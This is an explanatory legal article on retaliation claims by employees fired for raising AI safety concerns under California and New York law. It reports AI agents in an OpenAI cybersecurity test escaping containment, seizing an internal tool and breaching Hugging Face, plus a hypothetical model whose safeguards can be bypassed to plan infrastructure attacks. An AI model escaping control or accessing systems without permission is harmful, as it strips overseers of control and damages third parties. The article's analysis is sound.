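# Retaliation claims by employees fired after raising AI safety concerns: California and New York whistleblower law

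## At-will employment, retaliation claims and AI safety warnings

A retaliation claim is a civil suit in which a worker alleges that an employer punished them for an act the law protects. Former employees have brought such claims against Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, and xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. Google and Amazon faced earlier suits over AI work, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised related questions. These disputes fall mostly under state law. California's law matters most because the largest American AI developers are headquartered there, while New York's is important because its statute covers reports of danger as well as lawbreaking.

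### At-will employment and its exceptions

American employment is at will by default, which means either side may end it at any time. The employer doesn't need a good reason and usually doesn't have to give one. California's Labor Code contains the rule, and New York courts apply it as judge-made law. A contract can override it, for instance by setting a fixed term or requiring cause for dismissal, but most private-sector workers have no such contract.

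A firing can therefore be lawful even if it is unfair, mistaken or spiteful. Suppose a researcher tells her manager that a new model is dangerous, the manager fires her for saying so, and a month later the model causes the harm she predicted. If no statute or court-made rule covers her warning, the company can win a retaliation suit even if it admits all of this.

Legislatures and courts have made exceptions to at-will employment. Civil rights law forbids dismissal on grounds such as race or sex, and whistleblower statutes forbid dismissal for certain reports of wrongdoing. Courts in most states also let workers sue over a firing that violates public policy. According to *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (National Whistleblower Center and other groups, 2025), 47 states have some protection of this kind. California is one of them, and lawyers there call the claim a public-policy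 tort. New York's highest court declined to create such a claim in 1983, so workers there depend mostly on statutes.

No general federal statute fills the gaps. Congress has protected whistleblowers sector by sector, often after a disaster. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the Enron fraud led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to Dodd-Frank. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of danger, but only from government employees.

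An exception to at-will employment prohibits an employer from firing someone for one particular reason. A company may still dismiss a whistleblower for other reasons, such as missing deadlines or the closure of her team, so much of the dispute in a retaliation case is over the real reason she was fired.

### The parts of a retaliation claim

In a hypothetical case, a tester at a company that sells software for screening job applicants emails her manager that the tool marks down everyone over fifty. Two weeks later the company fires her.

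She first has to show that the email was a protected report, meaning a disclosure whose content, recipient and basis meet the conditions of a whistleblower statute. The content condition is easy to meet here because federal and state laws forbid age discrimination in hiring. Lawyers use the term "predicate law" for the law that the employee thought someone was breaking. The recipient condition is also easy to meet, since the main California and New York statutes both cover reports to a manager or a government agency, though neither lists the press. Her basis must be a reasonable belief, meaning one that a person with her knowledge could fairly hold, so she can be wrong about the software and still have a claim.

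The employee must also show that the employer punished them. Dismissal qualifies, and whistleblower statutes commonly cover demotion, suspension and threats as well. A researcher who quits in protest normally has no punishment to sue over unless the employer made the job intolerable.

The employee must then connect her report to the firing. Employers rarely write down that they fired someone for complaining, so the proof tends to be indirect, such as who knew about the report, how soon the dismissal followed, and whether her reviews had been good until then. California requires only that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the firing even if other reasons did too. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard even that can be to establish from outside. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks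 of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her objections played no part in the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, an accusation she denies. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it.

The employer can then deny any link between the tester's email and her firing, or argue that it would have fired her anyway for lawful reasons, which is called the same-decision defence. For example, it might produce a list of planned layoffs, dated before her email, with her name on it. California requires the employer to prove this defence by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that it is highly probable, not just more likely than not.

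A worker who wins a retaliation claim may recover lost pay and other damages, and in some cases get the job back. The amounts and any additional penalties depend on the statute.

### Five kinds of AI safety warning

"AI safety" covers complaints that have little in common legally. For the purposes of a retaliation claim they fall into five kinds:

- **Danger to workers:** a technician reports that a warehouse robot doesn't stop when someone steps into its path.
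- **Danger to users:** a product manager reports that a chatbot gives suicidal teenagers advice on methods.
- **Unlawful output:** a tester reports that a lending model turns down applicants because of their race.
- **False statements to investors or the public:** an engineer reports that the company advertised a safety test its model had failed.
- **Catastrophic risk that no law yet forbids:** a researcher reports that a model could help a novice bring down a power grid.

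Sorting the warnings into five kinds is useful because most whistleblower statutes require a warning to be tied to some other law, and more laws apply to some kinds than to others. The technician can cite workplace-safety law, and the tester can cite anti-discrimination law. The engineer can cite securities law if the false claim went to investors, and consumer-protection law if it went to customers.

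Warnings about danger to users are only sometimes protected. The National Whistleblower Center and its co-signers cite the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods. OpenAI's systems reportedly picked up warning signs, and the groups write that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting such concerns outside the company. That seems too strong. An employee in California who reasonably believed that the product broke a consumer-protection statute would have been protected in reporting this to a government agency. Without that belief, being sure that the chatbot was hurting children would not have been enough.

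Many warnings raise more than one kind of concern, and a lawyer will look for one covered by a law. A researcher worried about attacks on power grids may have a better claim if she also wrote that the company had misdescribed its test results to investors. The wording of her email, written months before she thought of suing, can decide the case.

### Why a danger that no law forbids is hardest to protect

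Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising the company. His refusal put his vested equity at risk. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, gives press estimates of the equity's value as $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

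On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction through loss of control over AI systems. Broad confidentiality agreements, they wrote, stopped them from speaking to anyone but the companies. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

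A reasonable belief can be mistaken, but under most statutes it has to be a belief that someone is breaking a law. A researcher who thinks her employer is about to do something terrible but legal doesn't hold that belief, however good her evidence. She may therefore have a weaker claim than a researcher who reasonably but wrongly thinks the same conduct is illegal.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model that beats its competitors on many benchmarks. An internal evaluation then finds that a user who gets past the model's safeguards can, with a bit of effort, have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds protections that its own staff think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases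 the model. An employee tells a government agency in confidence, and the company fires him. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain, before any disaster, whether the company has broken a law, though a prosecutor might find a charge afterward because some American criminal statutes are very broad. They conclude that the employee might well have no recourse. They compare this uncertainty to the case of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. American courts took until 2005 to settle whether the services that followed it were legal.

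The example dates from mid-2025, before California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower provisions, which took effect in January 2026, protect some warnings of danger even where no one has broken a law, but they might still not protect the employee in the example. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Tens of millions of dollars is far below that, so he would have to argue that an infrastructure failure could kill or injure that many people. The public misstatement might give him another basis for a claim. He would have an easier argument in New York, where the danger need only be substantial and specific, and threaten public health or safety.

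Sayidali and colleagues give a more realistic example. In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. This is partly because a warning would have been most useful before the break-in, when there was only a badly secured test. Breaking into another company's computers is illegal, but it is much less clear that running such a test is.

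There is a case for keeping the protection narrow. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that a statute covering every sincere fear would let a disgruntled employee take trade secrets and call it a safety disclosure. Courts would also have to judge forecasts about which experts disagree. The usual compromise is to protect a report only if it concerns a substantial and specific danger and goes to a superior or a public authority. Federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades, and railroad workers have their own protection for reporting hazardous conditions.

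The letter's signatories asked for four commitments from companies rather than a statute: no agreements that bar risk-related criticism; an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body; a culture of open criticism; and no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported OpenAI's reply that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. That October, OpenAI published its raising-concerns policy, which prohibits retaliation. AIWI cautions that this promise may be voluntary and not legally binding, so a fired worker might not be able to enforce it in court.

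### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would add the missing protection to federal law for current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. Reports could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act on the problem. The bill does not list journalists, and Bullock and Arnold expect that it would also exclude highly speculative fears about the future.

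A worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court, with a jury. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an arbitration agreement could not keep the worker out of court.

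Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, showed it still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of December 2026, there were no reports that Congress had enacted either version.

### The state laws a claim can use

That leaves state law, where four provisions offer most of the protection. They differ in both whom they cover and what they protect. SB 53 covers the narrowest group, only some of the staff at frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models above a set amount of computation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the limits on eligibility to late amendments.

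| Law | Whom it covers | What the worker must report or do |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally, in any industry | Report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute, rule or regulation |
| California Labor Code, section 98.6 | Employees and job applicants | Use certain Labor Code rights, for example by complaining of unpaid wages or making a report that section 1102.5 protects |
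| California SB 53 | Employees of a frontier developer whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's own rules for developers |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and some independent contractors | Report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |

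## California: which reports section 1102.5 protects

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is California's general whistleblower law. It covers employees of AI companies regardless of their job or the size of the company's models. Justice Goodwin Liu traced the law's history in the California Supreme Court's decision in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu, 2023). The original 1984 law protected only reports to government agencies. The legislature extended it in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, to workers who refuse to break the law, and in 2013 to those who report problems inside the company. The 2013 change is especially important for AI safety because many warnings start as a message to a manager. The latest amendment listed in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, an entry in a legal database, took effect in January 2024.

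### What employers may not do

Subdivision (a) of section 1102.5 (text on FindLaw) bars employers from making or enforcing any policy that stops employees from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the government, or to people inside the company who can deal with it. A handbook that told staff never to contact a regulator without the legal department's approval would probably violate this, but a ban on talking to reporters would not. So the subdivision addresses only part of the complaint in the 2024 open letter from AI company employees, who also wanted to speak publicly about dangers that broke no law.

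Subdivision (b) matters most to a fired worker. It forbids retaliation against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation.

An employee can be protected before she reports anything. The subdivision also applies when the employer punishes her because it "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". Suppose a security team notices a researcher copying test logs, and the company fires her because it expects her to take them to the Attorney General. She has a possible claim if she had reasonable cause to believe that the logs showed a violation, but she would have difficulty proving what the company expected her to do. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, guidance for employers from the California Chamber of Commerce, has a separate entry for "perceived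 whistleblowers".

Subdivision (c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in a violation". An engineer could rely on it if her manager told her to delete records that a court had ordered the company to keep. But this subdivision omits the words "reasonable cause to believe". On a plain reading, a reasonable but mistaken belief that an order is illegal would protect an engineer who carries out the order and reports it, but not one who refuses it. Anyone who plans to refuse would be wise to report the problem as well.

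Section 1102.5 also bars a new employer from punishing an employee for a report she made in an earlier job, which matters in AI because researchers move among a few companies. "Employer" includes certain businesses that use workers supplied by a labour contractor, so a tester hired through an agency may be able to sue the AI company as well as the agency. Independent contractors have weaker protection because the section refers throughout to employees.

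Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, or of lawyer-client or doctor-patient communications. Companies can describe a lot of AI research as a trade secret, so an employee who attaches internal documents to her report gives the employer an argument for using this exception. She might avoid that by only describing the problem.

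### Who can receive a report

Subdivision (b) lists the recipients:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation;
- a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, to which the employee gives information or testimony.

Inside a company, section 1102.5 covers reports to the employee's manager, to more senior executives and probably to any compliance or safety team with power to investigate the problem. A report to a coworker without that power isn't covered. A post in a company-wide chat channel is harder to classify, though it should count if the employee's manager reads it.

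An employee can report outside the company to any government agency, and she doesn't have to try her manager first. Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice* gives the number of the Attorney General's hotline for such reports, which also takes complaints that a company has breached its fiduciary duty to shareholders, investors or employees. A caller reporting such a breach should still identify the statute or rule it violates, because section 1102.5 requires one.

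OpenAI's employees have had a more specific place to report since August 2026, when the state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. The state served a subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The investigators are part of a public body conducting an investigation, a type of recipient that section 1102.5 lists separately. An employee who gives them information still needs reasonable cause to believe that it shows a violation.

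Section 1102.5 doesn't protect reports to journalists, outside research groups, customers or the general public. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent report on the break-in. Section 1102.5 would not have protected an OpenAI employee who sent METR the logs on her own initiative. It also would not have protected an employee who warned Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face was the victim and could have acted on the warning fastest.

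An employee who tells her manager first and a reporter later is still protected for what she told the manager. The company will say that it fired her for talking to the reporter, and the case will depend on which disclosure led to the firing. She might also argue that the newspaper story made the company fear she would go to a regulator next. The words "may disclose" give that argument some support, but she would need evidence that the company had that fear.

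### Reports of what the employer already knows

When an employee reports a safety problem at an AI company, others there usually know about it already. Several people may have seen the same test results, and the manager who receives the warning may be the one who decided to ignore them. Until 2023, a California employer could argue that telling people about a problem they already knew of was not a disclosure.

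The case that settled the point began in April 2014, when a bartender at Kolla's, a nightclub in Orange County, told the owner that he hadn't paid her for her previous three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The state's Labor Commissioner sued under several laws and lost twice on the section 1102.5 claim. The trial court thought that the section didn't protect complaints to an employer, which had been true before 2013. The Court of Appeal corrected this error but still ruled against the Commissioner. It reasoned that disclosing something means revealing something new, and the owner already knew that he hadn't paid her.

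The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously. Liu pointed out that "disclose" can also mean to bring something into the open, and that lawmakers had used "report", "inform" and "complain" interchangeably when they discussed the statute. Under the narrower reading, he reasoned, an employee who knew that a colleague had already complained would lose protection for backing the colleague up, so employers and agencies would hear less corroborating evidence. He added that the person responsible for a violation is often best placed to correct it.

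A researcher's report can still be protected under section 1102.5 if it repeats a warning that three colleagues have already given, or if it goes to the executive who caused the problem. The rule fits AI companies well, because employees may raise several rounds of objections to a launch decision before anyone loses a job.

The section applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Without those words, companies could argue that safety staff who report faults are only doing what they are paid to do. That argument would have been especially strong against red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers must still believe that what they found shows a breach of law, so routine bug reports that they never thought of as a legal matter aren't protected.

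### Reasonable cause and mistakes about the law

To have "reasonable cause to believe", the employee must actually believe that the information shows a violation, and the belief must be reasonable. Liu described the requirement as one of "objective reasonableness".

A reasonable mistake about the facts doesn't defeat a claim, but until recently it was less clear whether a mistake about the law would.

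*Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, which the Court of Appeal decided on December 15, 2025, is the leading recent case on which reports section 1102.5 protects. Manuel Contreras found that he earned less than coworkers who did similar work. He researched his rights and spoke by phone with a deputy commissioner at the Labor Commissioner's Office, according to CDF Labor Law's *Mistaken Legal Theory Still Triggers Whistleblower Protection* (2025). He came to believe that the company was violating California's Equal Pay Act. But the Act forbids pay gaps based on gender, race or ethnicity, as Ettinger (2025) explains in *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, and none of these explained his lower pay. The company fired him after he accused it of breaking the law.

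A jury awarded Contreras more than $182,000, but the trial judge threw out the verdict on the whistleblower claim. According to Lewitt Hackman's *Wage Complaints in California*, Contreras had testified that he didn't think his sex, race or ethnicity explained the gap, and the judge concluded that he had relied on a "non-existent law". The Court of Appeal restored the verdict. It agreed that an employee can't rely on a law that doesn't exist, but found that Contreras didn't have to prove an actual violation and had pointed to "some legal foundation for his suspicion", as quoted in Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*.

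The distinction between misreading a real law and relying on one that doesn't exist is useful in AI cases. An engineer has misread a real law if she tells her manager that SB 53 requires the company to report an incident to the state, and the incident turns out to fall just outside the statute's definition. Suppose her colleague writes that the company is legally required to stop training any model that deceives its testers. If he just assumed that such a law must exist, his report is the kind that the court in *Contreras* said it would not protect.

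An AI company would try to confine the decision to its facts. Contreras had a tenth-grade education, as the National Law Review notes. According to Fair Measures, a training firm, jurors read the same list of frequently asked questions that he had read and found his mistake reasonable for a layperson. A jury may be less likely to find such a mistake reasonable in a research scientist who has a doctorate and can consult a company lawyer. But expertise in machine learning isn't expertise in consumer law, and the law on AI is new enough for lawyers to disagree about it. Green Thumb warned that the ruling would lead to a great many claims, but an employee still has to persuade a jury that the mistake was reasonable and that the complaint contributed to the firing.

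### Laws that an AI warning can cite

The breach of law is the hardest condition for many AI safety warnings to meet. In *Kolla's*, the lawyer the Supreme Court appointed to defend the ruling in the nightclub's favour argued that a broad reading would turn everyday disputes into whistleblower cases. Liu answered that the reasonableness requirement excludes reports involving "only disagreements over discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics" and similar matters. When to release a model, how long to test it and how much risk to accept are all discretionary decisions unless some law governs them. Current and former OpenAI employees have warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but that warning, however serious, does not by itself describe a violation.

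**Workplace safety** law is the easiest predicate law to use, because California employers have a general duty to keep their workplaces safe as well as many specific rules to follow. A technician who reports that a robot swings its arm into a walkway is describing a probable violation, even if he has never read the rules. But these laws protect people at work, so they are little help to an employee worried about a chatbot's users.

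**Discrimination law** is relevant to warnings about software that screens job applicants, sets pay or chooses tenants. Section 1102.5 doesn't say that the employer must be the one breaking the law. This could help a tester at a company that only sells hiring software, since its customers may break the law when they use the software to reject applicants. California also has separate rules against retaliation for complaints about discrimination and workplace safety (Seyfarth Shaw, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025), so an employee with either kind of complaint may have more than one claim.

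**Securities law** applies to private companies too, so a false claim about safety in a fundraising presentation would be a strong basis for a report. Safety staff would likely have trouble learning of such a claim, because they don't usually see what the company tells investors.

**Consumer-protection law** covers more AI warnings, but less certainly. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A product manager who knows that a chatbot gives suicidal teenagers advice on methods can compare the chat logs with what the company tells parents about its safeguards. If they don't match, she can report that the company is misleading its customers. Public officials increasingly treat such harms as legal matters. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states other than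 California sued OpenAI in October 2026, and that many of their accusations resemble those Meta had recently settled. An employee in California would still do better to cite a California or federal statute.

**SB 53** makes some AI safety failures illegal. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Ordinarily, an employee who reports that a company ignored its own safety policy has no statutory violation to cite, but a developer covered by these duties breaks the law if it ignores its published framework. Because SB 53 is a state statute, any employee of the developer can report a violation of it under section 1102.5, even though SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers only employees in risk-management jobs. This partly answers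 Winshell's criticism of those limits, but only for breaches of the statute.

**Computer-crime law** became relevant to AI testing with the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. It alleges that the company violated section 502 of the Penal Code, which forbids knowingly entering a computer system without permission. To keep OpenAI from blaming its agents, LASST relies on a provision in force since January 2026 that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST also alleges that employees or officers either knew about the access or deliberately avoided learning about it (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face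 hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST's account of the dates shows why the timing of a warning could matter. LASST alleges that agents found a way from the test environment to the internet by May 26 and took control of an internal software tool on June 26. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face came on July 10 and 11. An employee who warned in early May that the environment looked easy to escape would have been describing bad engineering. If she had reported in June that agents were using other companies' systems without permission, she could have cited section 502.

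Section 1102.5 might protect a warning on July 7 that the new tests would lead to a break-in. Subdivision (b) covers information that "discloses a violation", and OpenAI could argue that a crime nobody has committed yet isn't a violation. Her lawyer would reply that she reasonably believed the violations had already begun. If she had refused to restart the tests, subdivision (c) would cover future violations, but she might have to prove that the restart would in fact have caused one.

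### California's suit against OpenAI

The state has since offered a theory under which an employee could have cited the law earlier. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety.

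Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it removed safeguards from experimental versions and missed signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

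If Bonta is right, running a dangerous test without proper containment can be illegal in itself, even if no agent has broken into anything. An employee who reports such a test would no longer have to wait for a crime. She can also now cite a pleading in which the state's chief law officer says that this kind of conduct violates California law. The court found Contreras's belief reasonable even though he had much less support for it.

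The suit is a limited source of predicate law because it contains allegations that a judge may reject. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that faces "every major AI lab". The timing also matters, since an employee who warned her manager in June can't have based her belief on a complaint that Bonta filed in November. Her lawyer could still use the complaint to show that a well-informed person might think the testing illegal, but she would need her own basis for that belief at the time of her warning.

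Of the two legal theories, the claim that OpenAI misled the public is safer for an employee to use, because she can compare a public statement with an internal fact. Public nuisance is riskier because it comes close to treating the danger itself as the violation. An employer would object that a nuisance is a harmful condition, not a breach of a statute or rule. The employee could answer that California's Penal Code makes maintaining a public nuisance a misdemeanour. A court might still hesitate to accept nuisance as the basis for every report of a serious risk, because that would leave very little of the rule that disagreements over discretionary decisions aren't protected. The word "unfair" in the Unfair Competition Law raises the same difficulty. LASST argues that making outsiders bear the consequences of unsafe decisions is an unfair practice, and on that theory almost any safety complaint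 would qualify.

Employees of other AI companies can also make some use of the suit. OpenAI replied that every major lab has the same problem, which gives staff at those labs reason to ask whether their own employer's testing is any different. Four advocacy groups had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court to halt further development of the companies' models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That suit names more employers, but it should carry less weight as evidence of what the law forbids, because campaigners filed it rather than an official who enforces the law.

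### Two emails about the same test

In June, a tester at an AI company learns that agents have escaped from a test environment. She writes to her manager: "This is unsafe. We need to stop before something terrible happens." The company fires her a week later.

Section 1102.5 doesn't require the tester to have named a law. Nothing in the *Kolla's* opinion suggests that the bartender cited a statute when she asked for her wages. But the rule that employers must pay for work is common knowledge, and no rule about containing AI agents is as familiar. The company will say that the tester only disagreed with a decision about acceptable risk. She can testify that she also thought the test was illegal, but a jury will have only her word for it, given after she had a reason to sue.

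Suppose she had written this instead: "The agents have been on the internet since May and they're using other people's servers without permission. I think that's a computer crime. We also tell customers that we only test in a sealed environment, which isn't true." This email reports facts, connects them to existing laws and shows what she believed at the time. Her report may still be protected even if she is wrong about the computer crime, for instance because the company didn't know what the agents were doing.

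A complaint with no facts behind it isn't protected just because it uses legal language. If an employee wrote only that a test was "unsafe and illegal", the company would ask which law she had in mind, and she would need a reasonable answer. But a technician who writes "this is unsafe" about a robot that has just knocked over a coworker may not need to add anything, because a manager can be expected to know that the law requires a safe workplace.

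## Section 98.6, workplace-safety law and the public-policy tort

Lawyers who sue under section 1102.5 usually plead other claims too, because an email that reports a concern may meet the requirements of one law but not another. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code can make it easier to link the firing to the report. Section 6310 protects complaints about danger at work, even if the employee doesn't say which law the employer broke. Courts created the public-policy tort, which lets the employee seek tort damages.

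### How section 98.6 borrows from other laws

Section 98.6 forbids employers to punish an employee or job applicant for complaining of unpaid wages or filing a claim with the Labor Commissioner. Whistleblowers can also use the section, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) sets out in full, because it protects the conduct described in Chapter 5 of another part of the Labor Code. Section 1102.5 is in that chapter, so a report that it protects should also be protected under section 98.6. The reference to Chapter 5 doesn't help an employee whose warning falls outside section 1102.5.

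Section 98.6 also refers to section 96(k). The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* describes section 96(k) as letting the Labor Commissioner take over claims for wages lost through retaliation for lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the employer's premises. Even with this provision, a researcher fired over an interview she gave on a Saturday would probably need some other law that protects the interview. Section 98.6 also covers the exercise of "any rights", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) cites a 2004 appeal decision as reading that phrase to mean rights under the Labor Code.

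An employer also may not punish an employee because a relative has made a protected report or because the employer thinks the relative has. Sections 1102.5 and 6310 contain the same rule, which could matter to couples who work for the same AI company.

### The 90-day presumption

The main reason to plead section 98.6 is the presumption of retaliation that SB 497 added in January 2024. Senator Smallwood-Cuevas, who wrote the bill, said the Labor Commissioner's most recent report showed that the office had dismissed just over 90 per cent of retaliation complaints. She blamed this largely on the difficulty of proving an employer's motive without access to its records.

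Section 98.6 now creates "a rebuttable presumption in favor of the employee's claim" if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of conduct the section protects. Suppose a tester emails her manager on March 1 that the company's hiring software discriminates by age, and the company fires her on April 15. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, she would have to show that the company knew of the email and then fired her. The court would presume that the email led to the firing. She would still have to show that the email was a protected report, because the presumption concerns only the reason for the firing.

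Under the statute, the 90 days run from the protected activity, although the committee's analysis in places uses the day the employer learned of it. If an employee secretly reports to a regulator in March and the company finds out and fires her in August, she can still sue, but under the statute's wording she is too late for the presumption.

It is less clear what the employer must do in reply. Smallwood-Cuevas said that the bill would shift the burden of proof, which suggests that the company must persuade the court that it had a legitimate reason. The committee's detailed explanation describes a lighter burden, under which the company only has to produce evidence of such a reason and the employee must then show that it is a pretext. If that reading is right and a researcher is dismissed in a round of layoffs, a layoff plan with her name on it could be enough to rebut the presumption, and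 she would have to prove that someone put her name there because of her report.

Either way, the presumption doesn't protect an employee who has misbehaved. The committee said, for example, that an employer could safely fire a worker caught stealing the day after asserting a right. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents objected that courts already considered timing, and that a firing within 90 days could be weak evidence of retaliation if the employee had received a raise or promotion in between. Employers can still use such facts to rebut the presumption.

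SB 497's presumption is only in section 98.6 and the Equal Pay Act, but some accounts describe it more broadly. Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Whistleblower Retaliation in California*, a summary by a law firm that defends employers, describes it as covering any punishment within 90 days of "a protected disclosure". Crowell & Moring's *Amendments to California's Retaliation Law Lighten the Burden for Employees* (2023) lists section 1102.5 among the provisions that the bill amended to help employees make their initial case, but the bill's change to that section concerned a civil penalty. The committee's analysis described section 1102.5 as already having a 90-day presumption, but the section's text doesn't contain one.

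A whistleblower who wants the presumption therefore needs to plead section 98.6. The law firm LCW reads that section as covering certain whistleblowing under section 1102.5. The wording supports this reading because the presumption immediately follows a sentence that mentions Chapter 5. An employer would answer that the legislature amended section 1102.5 in the same bill and chose not to add a presumption there. That is a good reason not to apply the presumption to a section 1102.5 claim, but a weak one for a section 98.6 claim, because the legislature did add the presumption to section 98.6.

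As of December 2026, no appellate court appears to have decided whether the presumption applies when a section 98.6 claim rests on a section 1102.5 report. Lawmakers don't seem to have clarified this either, since Counsel Stack's *California § 98.6* lists SB 497 as the section's latest amendment. A lawyer should plead the presumption but prepare to prove the case without it.

### When an AI hazard is a workplace hazard

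Section 6310, as FindLaw prints it, protects an employee who complains of "unsafe working conditions, or work practices, in their employment or place of employment". She can complain to her employer, to Cal/OSHA (the state's workplace-safety agency), or to another agency responsible for worker safety. The section also protects employees who report a work-related injury or serve on a safety committee.

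The complaint must be "bona fide", which courts take to mean in good faith. This is easier to satisfy than section 1102.5, which requires the employee's belief to be reasonable as well as sincere. But the employee must make clear that she is worried about safety. Christopher Veto complained more than a dozen times of smelling marijuana at his workplace at Boeing, the aircraft maker, and investigators found nothing to support his complaints. In *Veto v. the Boeing Company* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that he had no reasonable belief that anyone was breaking the law, so his section 1102.5 claim failed. His section 6310 claim failed because he had mainly wanted to move his desk or work from home, and had expressed no concern about safety. The decision is unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent.

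The words "their employment or place of employment" exclude most warnings about AI products. A robot that swings its arm at the engineers testing it is a workplace hazard, but the danger the same robot poses to a child in a customer's home is not. An engineer worried about both has reason to mention the test staff in her report, even if she thinks the child is in greater danger. The Department's *Employees Are Protected OSHA Retaliation* confirms that she can complain on behalf of coworkers, so she doesn't have to work near the robot herself to make the complaint.

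A section 6310 claim is harder to make when the danger is to a customer's employees. Suppose the company sells the robot to a warehouse, and an engineer at headquarters learns that it doesn't stop for people. Because the warehouse isn't her workplace, her section 6310 claim would be much weaker than that of a warehouse worker who complained to his own employer. She would do better to rely on section 1102.5.

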